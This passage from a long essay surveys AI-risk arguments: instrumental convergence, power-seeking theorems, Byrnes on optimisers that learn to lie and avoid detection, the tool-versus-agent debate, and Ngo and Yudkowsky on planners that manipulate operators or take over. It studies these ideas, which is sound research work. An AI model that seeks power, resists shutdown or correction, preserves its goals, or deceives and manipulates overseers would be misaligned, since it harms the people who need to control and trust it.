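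One remedy is for the system to pick at random from the top 1% of plans instead of choosing the one with the highest score. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor calls this quantilising. In the example, harmful plans make up at most one in 10,000 of that group, so the risk stays at about 0.01% however many plans the system compares. The average worth is about 2.6, as good as the best result in the table. But quantilising doesn't help with tasks that only one plan in a million can accomplish.

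The philosopher Thorstad doubts that anyone would need to write down future systems' objectives so crudely. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can identify the harm in Russell's example, but Thorstad tested only one plan, which almost anyone would reject. A search that used the model's judgements as its objective would compare millions of plans and might select one that the model had misjudged.

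### The argument from instrumental convergence

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2008 and 2012. It begins with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very capable AI need not share people's goals. Bostrom lists means that are useful for many of these goals, including staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Doing so on a large enough scale would bring the agents into conflict with people, who need some of the same resources and might try to switch them off.

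The goal can be harmless. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of $\pi$ could use an unlimited number of computers, and Bales and colleagues point out that one whose only goal was to prove theorems could use money to hire research assistants. A robot can't make coffee once someone has switched it off, so even if the robot has no separate survival instinct, a search that compares plans for making coffee will give a low score to any plan in which someone switches it off too early.

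The most disputed step is from "this would be useful" to "the agent will pursue it". In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one because it would take too much time and probably fail. The same can be true of an agent with a single goal. If it only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

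Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe requires agents to pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity, not just some power. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a good objection if the AI has many competing values. It has less force against a search with only one goal, because no other goal would count against robbing the bank.

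Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The obvious candidate is raising the probability of achieving the goal, and the formal work mostly assumes something like this.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument its first general mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. They define the power of a state $s$ as

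$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards, with each further step discounted by another factor of $\gamma$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A state is powerful if an agent starting there could do well under many different reward functions.

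In one of their toy environments, the agent can start by shutting down permanently, entering a room on the left, or entering a room on the right. It can't leave either room. The left room has one state where it can stay for good, and the right room has two. If the agent optimizes its average reward over an endless future, only where it ends up matters, so it has four places to settle, including shutdown.

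If we shuffle any list of rewards among the states in every possible way, then, leaving ties aside, shutdown gets the best reward of the four in only a quarter of the shuffles, so avoiding it is optimal in at least three quarters. Turner and colleagues had proved only that avoiding it is optimal in at least half. The higher figure comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli. The effect can get stronger with more options. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

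The general theorem applies when the set of possible futures after one move contains a relabelled copy of the set after another, provided the agent can't reach either set some other way. In the theorem, "most" means that for any reward function, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and acts optimally. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents and makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

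Trained systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the result to a wider class of "retargetable" decision-makers, which, roughly, pursue a different outcome when someone changes a setting such as the goal. Wentworth thinks a general search would have much the same property, so this assumption fits a goal-to-action mapper fairly well. But the extended result describes what a system would do under most settings, not which setting it will have.

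One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems is that they prove the wrong thing. They show that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but Turner and colleagues themselves label it a conjecture that agents would also take resources away from everyone else. "Power" in the theorems means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales.

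Another objection is a thought experiment in which the programmers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the AI does nothing but count sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 places to settle and the rest of the world has three, about 97% of the shuffles favour Dreamland. Adding Dreamland would therefore be an easy solution to the problem if the theorem is a good guide to behaviour. But if a clever AI would treat all 97 states as much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what it would do, including whether it would avoid shutdown.

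A defender could reply that goals usually depend on differences between states of the outside world, but not on differences between ways of counting sheep. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption.

Thorstad's third objection is to the shuffling itself. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Three quarters of the ways to shuffle the values he places on these four outcomes would make a crime his favourite. It doesn't follow that he could easily have become a criminal, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make that more likely, because the process that gave him his values did not pick from the shuffles at random. Training doesn't pick at random either, though neither side can use the mathematics to show how closely it ties a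 system's goals to what its developers wanted.

### What agents with random goals would choose

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. In his model, every possible world has the same expected appeal to her. A world's actual appeal is as likely to be above that level by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and it is independent of the appeal of other worlds.

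When Sia makes a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, because every set of desires that favours one action has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other. For example, she would be as likely to prefer seizing a power station as dancing the Macarena.

With more options, or a series of choices, Gallow does find some biases. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she is more likely to choose actions whose results are more certain. The spread of an action's possible appeal is proportional to

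$$\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that action $A$ leads to world $W$. This equals 1 when the action leads to one world for certain, and only 0.5 when four worlds are equally likely. Averaging over several worlds pulls the appeal towards the middle, and an action with middling appeal rarely comes first out of three or more.

Sia also favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose there are 100 prizes, and she can take one today or wait and choose from the others tomorrow. Today's prize will be her favourite only about 1% of the time, so she will almost always wait. This is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. She also tends to keep her current desires. Suppose she could choose either $a$ or $b$ with her current desires, but would certainly choose $a$ with new ones. There are then three possibilities: $a$ with her current desires, $b$ with her current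 desires, and $a$ with new desires. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

A preference for having more choices later can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying and another choice if she lives. A random Sia would be much more likely to play, because more possible plans begin that way. He also notes that Sia might face fewer choices in a future without people, since other agents keep forcing new decisions on her. He concludes that these biases give some grounds for concern but don't show that, as Bostrom had suggested, catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

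When Gallow posted a draft online, a commenter objected that none of his models included the actions that matter, such as gaining resources that Sia could use later. The commenter proposed a world with a million time steps in which an agent can invest early in technology and intelligence, and expected that doing so would serve most random goals. Gallow replied that more plans begin with gaining power, which would bias Sia towards it, but such plans usually leave more to chance, which would bias Sia against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

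Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, settles some cases of this kind. He represents a situation as the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent in it could bring about. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, because the agent can't do worse there and for some goals does better. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because whatever the agent wants, it can shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Gallow had objected that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his results are not trivial, because an agent that gains in this way will also accept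 some sacrifice or risk to get there.

The two philosophers differ partly over what counts as an outcome. Gallow allows Sia to care about how a result came about, so milk from an honest shop and milk from a robbery are different outcomes, and no set of options ever contains another. In Tarsney's model several paths can lead to the same outcome. Tarsney's model fits Shapira's mapper better, because a goal that somebody types in usually describes a result and not the way to reach it. Gallow's fits an AI that has learned to care about its methods. (Tarsney thinks such an AI might still lean towards power if nobody knew anything about its preferences, since a dislike of power would be no likelier than a liking for it.)

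Tarsney also proved a limit to his own argument. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one of them to a probability of one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first situation, because it can rule that outcome out, while in the second the outcome would still have a one-in-six chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where it can get that outcome with a probability of one half instead of one third. So neither situation gives agents in general more power, and no definition of power could rank every pair of situations and still predict what random agents will choose.

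This problem goes away if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because nothing could serve its goals better. But an attempt to get absolute power might fail. If absolute power is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0, an agent should try only if its chance of success is higher than the value it expects without trying. The parcel planner that phones ahead already expects 0.94, so it would prefer trying to take over the world only if its chance of success were above 94%. An agent that expects only 0.01 without more power would try if its chance were above 1%.

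Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence will predict behaviour best if some AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world with many rivals where seizing power is dangerous. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if everyone in a group would happily accept any pizza toppings that someone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Bales and colleagues criticise both sides on the same grounds, and recommend studying the goals that future systems are likely to develop.

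Even goal preservation, the convergent goal that Gallow found most plausible, is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can be fully rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. In a discussion of the paper, one reader replied that developers will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present goals anyway. The basic search loop does this, because it applies the system's current objective to every forecast, including those in which a different objective has replaced it.

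### Byrnes on mild objectives that become extreme

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls planning algorithms and reinforcement learners "ruthless-ifiers". He argues that if one is given the mild-sounding objective that it is good if a person is happy, it will maximise the probability that the person is happy, perhaps by forcibly drugging them. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying".

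Suppose a lie gains a system 5 points, and people deduct 100 whenever they catch it lying. Lying then raises the system's expected score whenever the chance of being caught is below 5%, and so does anything that lowers that chance and takes little effort. If the system lost 100 points for every lie, whether or not anybody noticed, lying would never raise its score. The incentive to lie and avoid detection therefore comes from a reward that depends on what people can detect. It doesn't require an unbounded objective, since a gain of a few points is enough.

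The happiness example doesn't need an unbounded objective either. A probability can't exceed 1, but a search that scores plans only by this probability will still return one that drugs someone to raise it from 0.99 to 0.999. A bound does make the problem easier to fix. Drugs could add at most 0.01 here, so any larger penalty for forced drugging would rule them out, as long as the system can't drug people without incurring the penalty. If the objective were instead the total number of happy people, with no upper limit, a large enough gain could outweigh any fixed penalty.

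A planner that is certain of its objective also has a reason to prevent people from changing it. Russell has proposed building systems that are uncertain about what people want. Such a system would have a reason to allow corrections, because it would treat them as information about what people want. This helps only if the system's rule for learning from people's behavior is sound, because a search could exploit flaws in that rule too. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to make such algorithms reliably non-ruthless. He says humans evolved social instincts that do this, but programmers don't know how to build an equivalent.

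His evidence comes mostly from researchers who built planners and reinforcement learners before large language models became dominant. He says they found these systems ruthless by default, "when they work at all". The boat that circled for points is typical. Many of these systems had one simple objective and no knowledge of what people would think of their behaviour, so they are much better evidence about Shapira's kind of search than about a system that has learned from a large part of human writing.

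Byrnes accepts much of this. He excludes systems that get their abilities by imitating people, because the people they imitate are mostly not ruthless. A commenter suggested that a language model could become a consequentialist through further reinforcement learning and still keep the human-like goals it had learned by imitation. Byrnes doubted that those goals would last. He argued that a system that goes on making discoveries for a very long time needs some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and that if it keeps the ones that get results, the influence of the original human data will gradually fade.

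## Whether hard tasks require a dangerous planner

A search that only prints its best plan cannot carry out that plan itself. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2012 that advanced AI should work this way. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised Yudkowsky's research organisation, partly for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

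Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion page that reprints his argument, includes his outline of how a tool differs from an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, and so could leave out the instruction to act. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and let people decide. He expected such an AI to be far safer than an agent and still extraordinarily useful.

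In the parcel example, a tool would still put the truck at the top of its list, but the sender would see the wheat field on the route and choose the courier. This works only if the sender understands the plan, and Yudkowsky replied that people often wouldn't. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could justify a move only with a tree of billions of move sequences, and perhaps nobody could confirm that a recommended DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer. Developers could require understandable plans, but the system would then have to choose explanations for their effect on users' beliefs, which could let it mislead them. Yudkowsky left open that a tool might be somewhat safer, but he denied that the mathematics of a safe tool is much easier to get right.

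Both arguments hold for some scoring rules. Google Maps scores a route by things like distance and traffic, so a route can't score better by misleading the driver. But if a tool scored each report by what would happen after somebody read it, it would favour reports that manipulate the reader. Removing the instruction to act from a tool's code is therefore not enough to make it safe if people's reactions can raise the score.

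### Understanding much and pursuing little

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a more ambitious form of this hope. Ngo thought that AI could become much better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them for a long time. Human ancestors had to survive all day rather than solve maths problems. Their genes also passed on so little knowledge that each child had to learn about the world almost from scratch, which favoured general learners. Ngo argued that neural networks face much less of this pressure in training. Yudkowsky accepted both points about evolution but not Ngo's conclusion.

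Yudkowsky's reason was a distinction between shallow and deep ways of solving problems. A shallow solver has memorised a huge number of small patterns, as he thought GPT-3 had, and fails on examples slightly outside its data. A deep method works across subjects. People prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with each other, so he expected an AI with equally deep methods to be able to apply them to tools and people as well as theorems. In his analogy, developers might get a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't train an excellent driver of red cars that couldn't drive blue ones.

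Hard problems contain many subproblems, and Yudkowsky thought that training would usually find one set of overlapping methods for all of them before it found a separate solution to each. Ngo replied that people also tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind that can see can also hear. Neither man had a way to measure how much mathematics, science and taking over the world have in common.

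They came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that a fairly shallow AI, trained by setting itself problems, might prove something like the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, just by having a broad memory and searching deeply. It would need some outer program to direct the search, but that program might not have to think about itself or the world. Science seemed harder to him because people have to judge the results, and the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means searching for set-ups with particular consequences.

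Ngo thought these were matters of degree. He saw analysing a file of particle collider results as very different from controlling a body, and thought an AI trained on experiments lasting a few days might lose track of its task after a week, because its training had not rewarded remembering for longer. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI's abilities can extend beyond what it was trained on. As he remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL was trained with a window of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and then worked with about 4,000. He agreed that an AI would be safer if it only studied observations it had not helped produce.

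But he doubted that such an AI could do what he thought the world needed. He expected that within three months to two years of the first human-level AI, many groups would be able to build one that could destroy the world. He thought somebody would have to use an early system for a "pivotal act" that prevented this. His stand-in example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He told Ngo that he could easily build a safe system if it didn't have to be capable of saving the world. Part of his pessimism therefore came from his forecast of how soon dangerous AI would spread. Someone who rejects that forecast can consider much more modest uses of AI worthwhile.

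Ngo then asked about a system that makes superhuman plans but only writes them down. Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from how hard the plan is to find. He said that if a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person retypes them into an email. Ngo suggested that a planner could answer questions about imaginary situations without choosing its answers to influence the real world. Yudkowsky granted that this would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", because anyone could next ask the same planner about the real situation.

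Ngo suggested that training might tilt a planner towards spending 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky considered 1% lethal. If designing a nanomachine took the equivalent of 10,000 hours of thought, 1% would be 100 hours, which is plenty of time to form a plan against the operators. But the planner would spend those hours that way only if it were already looking for ways to manipulate people, and Ngo hoped that training might give it little reason to start.

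### Counting the plans that would work

A few months later, Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, tried to work out what Yudkowsky had meant. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) presents a lightly fictionalised conversation between Raemon and Wentworth, who imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most plans do nothing useful. Those near the top mostly involve acquiring resources and choosing actions for their results, because of instrumental convergence. Most ways of acquiring resources conflict with human values, because those values are complicated and choosing a plan only for its effectiveness does not ensure that it is compatible with all of them.

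The argument so far involves no agent, and Wentworth concludes that even an honest, well-understood oracle (a system that only answers questions) would probably return a dangerous plan. He says people imagine asking it for 100 plans and finding that half are reasonable, when they might have to read an enormous number to find a good one. He attributes the problem to "the actual raw difficulty of the search" rather than to the AI that does the searching.

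The conclusion depends on how one counts plans. One commenter imagined that the oracle's output is a chemical mixture to be injected into patients. A mixture of nanobots that seize power and then research a cure would qualify, but it needs a vast number of coordinated parts, so a random search would find ordinary drugs far more often. Most harmful answers would be poisons that kill both the tumour and the patient. If the output is instead a program running on a server, it can't reach a patient without gaining some influence over people or equipment, and gaining more would then be a smaller step. The share of dangerous plans could therefore differ greatly between two systems with the same goal.

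Another reader asked why it matters whether good plans are one in a hundred or one in ten billion. On the logarithmic scale of optimisation power, these are 7 bits and 33 bits. The reader argued that someone who can tell good plans from bad can train a network to imitate those judgements, then use reinforcement learning to find plans that the network approves. A critic answered that if each plan takes ten hours to assess, finding one good plan among a hundred million would take about 100,000 years. The reader replied that a learner can improve by comparing bad plans with slightly better ones. Researchers had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way, by asking people which of two clumsy attempts looked more like a backflip.

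This answers the problem of rarity better than the problem of mistakes. Suppose, as another commenter did, that there are $10^{50}$ harmful plans for every good one, and that reviewers mistake one harmful plan in a million for a good one. Then $10^{44}$ harmful plans pass for each good one. Nine independent reviews of the same quality would reverse the odds, to one harmful plan for every 10,000 good ones:

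$$10^{50} \times (10^{-6})^9 = 10^{-4}.$$

But if all nine reviewers overlook the same kind of harm, the last eight reviews add little. Nobody knows the real ratio, so the calculation shows only how much the argument depends on the checks being independent.

Nate Soares, who moderated the 2021 conversation, gave a different reason to distrust a list of plans. He argued that many hard projects are too unpredictable to write out in advance. A complete plan for forty experiments with two possible results each would need about a trillion branches, although the researchers would see only forty results. A shorter plan would be "run the experiment, think about the result and decide what to do next", which leaves the thinking to whoever or whatever carries it out. If another AI carries it out, Soares argued, that AI is the one people need to align. If the oracle instead takes in new results and recommends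 each next step, people rely on its judgement throughout, much as they would with an agent.

Commenters tested this with chess, asking whether a superhuman oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. One traced an opening in which Carlsen or other strong players usually gave the same replies, and found that even its first six moves would go as planned only about 20% of the time, while a typical game takes around thirty. Soares accepted that some plans can be compressed without handing them to another reasoner, and he thought fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer. His argument is strongest for projects in which each surprise changes what to do next and the people involved can't work out the change themselves.

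### Ngo's ladder

Ngo responded to Raemon's dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with a series of tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA, solving the alignment problem, and taking over the galaxy.

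The argument has the same structure for each task, but Ngo said it was clearly wrong about chess and very likely wrong about the poem. He guessed that it was also wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. He conceded that a search for an AI able to plan the conquest of the galaxy would very likely produce a misaligned agent. Curing cancer falls between these extremes. People need a lot of agency to do it, but they are also badly suited to abstract thinking, which is why machines with almost no agency can beat them at chess. Ngo asked why less agentic systems couldn't beat them at curing cancer too.

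One commenter replied that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the world. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, but starting a company is hard and involves employees, customers and rivals. Ngo said this made sense but questioned the threshold, asking why danger should begin at that degree of difficulty and entanglement rather than at half or ten times as much. Another commenter admitted that nobody knew the threshold, but thought that running a company that sells a real product in a competitive industry was well past it. The commenter's reason was that an AI that can outwit its competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

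Others argued that even chess is safe only because programmers restrict the program to chess moves. A planner that knew about the outside world might advise the player to hint at the grandmaster's affair by asking about a recent trip to Madrid. Ngo agreed that a highly capable agent would probably misbehave when given almost any task, so he thought its misbehavior would reveal little about the tasks themselves. He wanted to know how agentic the first AI able to do each task would be. He said a very agentic system might do a task better, but training for the task needn't produce one if a less agentic system can do it very well.

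Ngo based his hope on comparative advantage. He argued that humans took over the world before they solved the Riemann hypothesis because evolution shaped their intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics. AI trained for science might develop in the opposite order, making major discoveries while it was still relatively bad at gaining power. A reader objected that humans may have been slow to solve the problem partly because few of them tried, so a fair comparison would need a history in which solving it was everyone's main goal. Ngo also accepted that a sufficiently general system could take over the world easily even if it was worse at that than at anything else. This left open whether the first systems useful enough to reduce the danger would arrive before systems that general.

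### What the Riemann hypothesis shows about the higher rungs

Chess programs had been beating grandmasters for decades when Ngo wrote this. In November 2026, AI reached the third rung by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. A task can therefore be extremely hard for people without requiring a machine that takes over the world. This supports Ngo's guess about this rung and counts against any version of the plan-counting argument that relies on difficulty alone.

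The proof does less to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who had already named theorem-proving as a plausible exception. A program can check a fully formal proof line by line, whatever method produced it, and persuasion can't get an incorrect proof accepted. The proof's validity also doesn't depend on money, a laboratory or anyone's cooperation. A cancer drug, by contrast, needs trials in patients, and a new company has to deal with rivals who react to what it does. According to the replies to Ngo, these features would make the higher rungs dangerous, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has none of them.

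The result could still be evidence about comparative advantage, depending on what else the AI behind it can do. If the AI is brilliant at mathematics but poor at long projects and at influencing people, its mathematical ability has developed without the others, as Ngo hoped. If it is nearly as good at those, the case looks more like Yudkowsky's red and blue cars. It would also matter whether the system lacked the ability to gain power or had it and didn't use it, which a correct proof wouldn't show.

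Parts of the higher tasks may be as isolated as mathematics. A commenter on Raemon's dialogue imagined a computer with unlimited speed that simulates every arrangement of 100 atoms in a sealed virtual container and picks the one with the most useful chemistry. The search is enormous, but it scores each arrangement only on what happens inside the container, so affecting the people outside wouldn't raise a molecule's score. If enough cancer research can take this form, with people running the trials, much of the work on the fifth rung would resemble work on the third. Taking over a country can't be divided up like this, because other people's resistance is the main part of the problem.

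### Planning without the means to act

The higher rungs also require somebody to carry out the plan. In *Q&A* (Shapira, 2024), a listener named Danny gave the example of Andy Reid, a leading American football coach. Danny called Reid a great goal-to-action mapper who knows exactly what his team has to do to win, but said he would lose with a team of chimpanzees, schoolchildren or players who didn't want to cooperate. Danny argued that an AI without an army of robots would be in a similar position, because it would need people to follow its instructions precisely and couldn't get monkeys or dolphins to maintain power plants.

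Shapira's definition of a mapper already deals with part of this objection, because actions that are likely to work have to allow for players who make mistakes or refuse. Suppose a brilliant play would succeed 90% of the time if carried out correctly, but the players manage that only 30% of the time. A simpler play would succeed 50% of the time if carried out correctly, and they manage that 80% of the time. If a botched play always fails, the brilliant play works 27% of the time and the simple one 40%. A search that forecasts what the players will actually do picks the simple play. Its options could also include paying the players, persuading them or finding better ones.

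Danny is still right that good planning can't guarantee success. A team of chimpanzees might lose with every available play, and the best plan would only reduce the margin. How much an AI could achieve from inside a data centre therefore depends on what it can reach from there. It can reach a great deal of automated trade and manufacturing, and many people who follow instructions for pay without knowing who is behind them, but it can't reliably control people who know what it wants and are determined to stop it.

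The problem of disobedient players is smallest for the tool AI that Karnofsky proposed, because people ask a tool for a plan in order to follow it. Their freedom to refuse is also the main safeguard in his design. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pointed out that directions to a restaurant are probably harmless, but that people who followed long, complicated plans without understanding them could end up taking over the world on a tool's behalf without realising it. The commenter still thought a tool would have to be more intelligent than an agent to do this, though how much more was unclear.

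## How a system can learn its abilities from data instead

The oracles and planners in those arguments find their plans by comparing candidates. An experienced parcel dispatcher, after thousands of deliveries, can look at the address, the deadline and the weather and know whom to send with hardly any comparison. Most machine learning resembles the dispatcher more than the planner, and much of Pope's case against the goal-to-action mapper depends on this resemblance.

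In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge calls the planner's method direct optimisation and the dispatcher's method amortised optimisation. The distinction comes from statistics, and Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, had already used it to separate reinforcement learners that plan from those that learn a policy. In simplified notation, a direct optimiser solves each problem $x$ afresh:

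$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y U(y; x),$$

where $U$ scores each candidate answer $y$. An amortised optimiser fits one function to many solved problems:

$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f_\phi(x_i)\big).$$

Here $(x_i, y_i)$ are $N$ problems with their solutions, $f_\phi$ is a network with parameters $\phi$, and $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the recorded solution. After training, the answer to a new problem is $f_{\hat\phi}(x)$. This expression doesn't contain the score $U$, so the network can give good answers without calculating what makes them good.

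Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, also describes a variant that needs no solved examples. Training scores the network's own answers and adjusts the network to raise the score:

$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{N} U\big(f_\phi(x_i); x_i\big).$$

Reinforcement learning works roughly this way. It uses an objective again, though only during training, and the objective has the same omissions as before. If the score counts only whether parcels arrive on time, and the system tries crossing the wheat field often enough, it can learn to cross the field habitually, even though nobody demonstrated that route.

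### When learning is cheaper than searching

To amortise a cost is to spread it out. Suppose a search takes a million steps per problem, while a learned function takes a billion steps to train and a thousand to use. The two methods cost the same after

$$n = \frac{10^9}{10^6 - 10^3} \approx 1{,}001$$

problems. After a million problems, the search has used a trillion steps and the learned function about two billion.

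This leaves out the work of producing the examples, which Millidge considers the main difficulty. If training requires 100,000 solved problems and only the search can solve them, producing them takes another $10^{11}$ steps, and learning takes fewer steps in total than searching only after about 101,000 problems. Imitating people avoids most of this work, because people have already solved the problems and written down the answers.

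Amos gives the example of a network that learns to compress pictures of handwritten digits. A program that works out each picture from scratch takes about 8 seconds to find good compressed descriptions for 1,024 pictures. The learned function finds equally good ones in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos adds that this kind of learning works best when the solutions are predictable and the range of problems isn't too wide.

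Taking over the world is poorly suited to learning from data. It has no solved examples, and a system would need to do it only once, so the computation used for training could not be spread over many uses. But many of the skills it would require, such as programming and persuasion, come up constantly in ordinary work. A system could learn those efficiently from data and search only for a way to combine them.

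### What Millidge infers about safety

A direct optimiser with enough computing time can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour. A chess program that has played one opening a thousand times will drop it as soon as a deeper search finds something better. Millidge argues that a learned function is much more limited, because its response to a new problem depends on how it generalises from old ones.

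Millidge's example is asking a future language model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to solve alignment. He thinks this can't work even in theory, because the internet contains no such book. It contains only people's guesses about what one might say, and a better model would just predict those guesses more accurately. The model could still produce the right answer if it generalised wrongly in a lucky direction, but he expects this to happen less often as models improve. His argument applies to models that only predict text, since further training with rewards gives a model a goal other than matching text.

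If one dispatcher in 10,000 sent trucks through the wheat, a perfect imitator would do the same once in 10,000 deliveries, however much computation went into its training. A search that scored only punctuality would send a truck through the wheat whenever that route gave it the best chance of arriving on time. A direct optimiser's behaviour therefore depends almost entirely on its objective, and Millidge thinks this explains why Yudkowsky's school concentrates on getting the objective right. With a learned function, developers can also choose the dataset. If harmful actions are rare in that data, Millidge expects extra computation to make the system safer, because the computation goes into matching the data more closely.

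One reader objected that developers of reinforcement learners spend extra computation mostly on gathering more experience. The dataset then grows to include whatever the system has tried. Some of that will be the harmful solutions that a direct optimiser would have found, and the system learns any that score well. Removing them from the data might be as hard as removing them from a search. Millidge's argument is therefore much stronger for imitation learning than for reinforcement learning.

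Another reader questioned his claim that developers could predict how a learned system would behave on unfamiliar problems. Researchers can forecast fairly well how performance on familiar kinds of data improves with scale. But nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations a system might meet, so the reader saw no way to forecast precisely how its mistakes in them would decline.

### Pope's version of the argument

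A network could in principle follow an enormous number of policies, and Pope argues that training can pick out a competent one only if the data distinguish competent actions from incompetent ones. In his poetry example, labels that mark poems as moving or dull make this distinction. Since he expects people to be able to read such labels, at least in part, he concludes that a system's abilities won't go far beyond the areas where people can give it feedback. He applies the same argument to the ability to learn, pointing out that the finished GPT-4 is much better at learning new things than the same network with random parameters.

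Pope sees developers moving towards a method he calls "amortized imitation of known good trajectories". He used the phrase when Shapira asked him about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several games from self-play. MuZero fits the phrase only partly, because it also searches before each move.

People can often understand a label without understanding the action that led to it. They can tell that a patient recovered, for example, even if nobody knows how the drug worked or what it will do in ten years. Abilities and feedback can also come from different data. A language model that learns to predict chemistry textbooks learns how poisons work, but the correct answers for the missing words give it no feedback on whether to poison anyone. Its developers supply that feedback later, on far fewer examples. Pope's argument makes it unlikely that a system would become a superb bioengineer without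 relevant data, but it doesn't ensure that the feedback covers everything the system could do with those data.

Pope's partial answer to this is that the overseer doesn't have to be as intelligent as the system. He divides the human brain into a learning system and a much simpler steering system that provides rewards, and says that human values arise from their interaction. Shapira replies that the steering system usually gets another chance to correct a mistake, but wouldn't get one after an irreversible action.

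### Shard theory and what reward does

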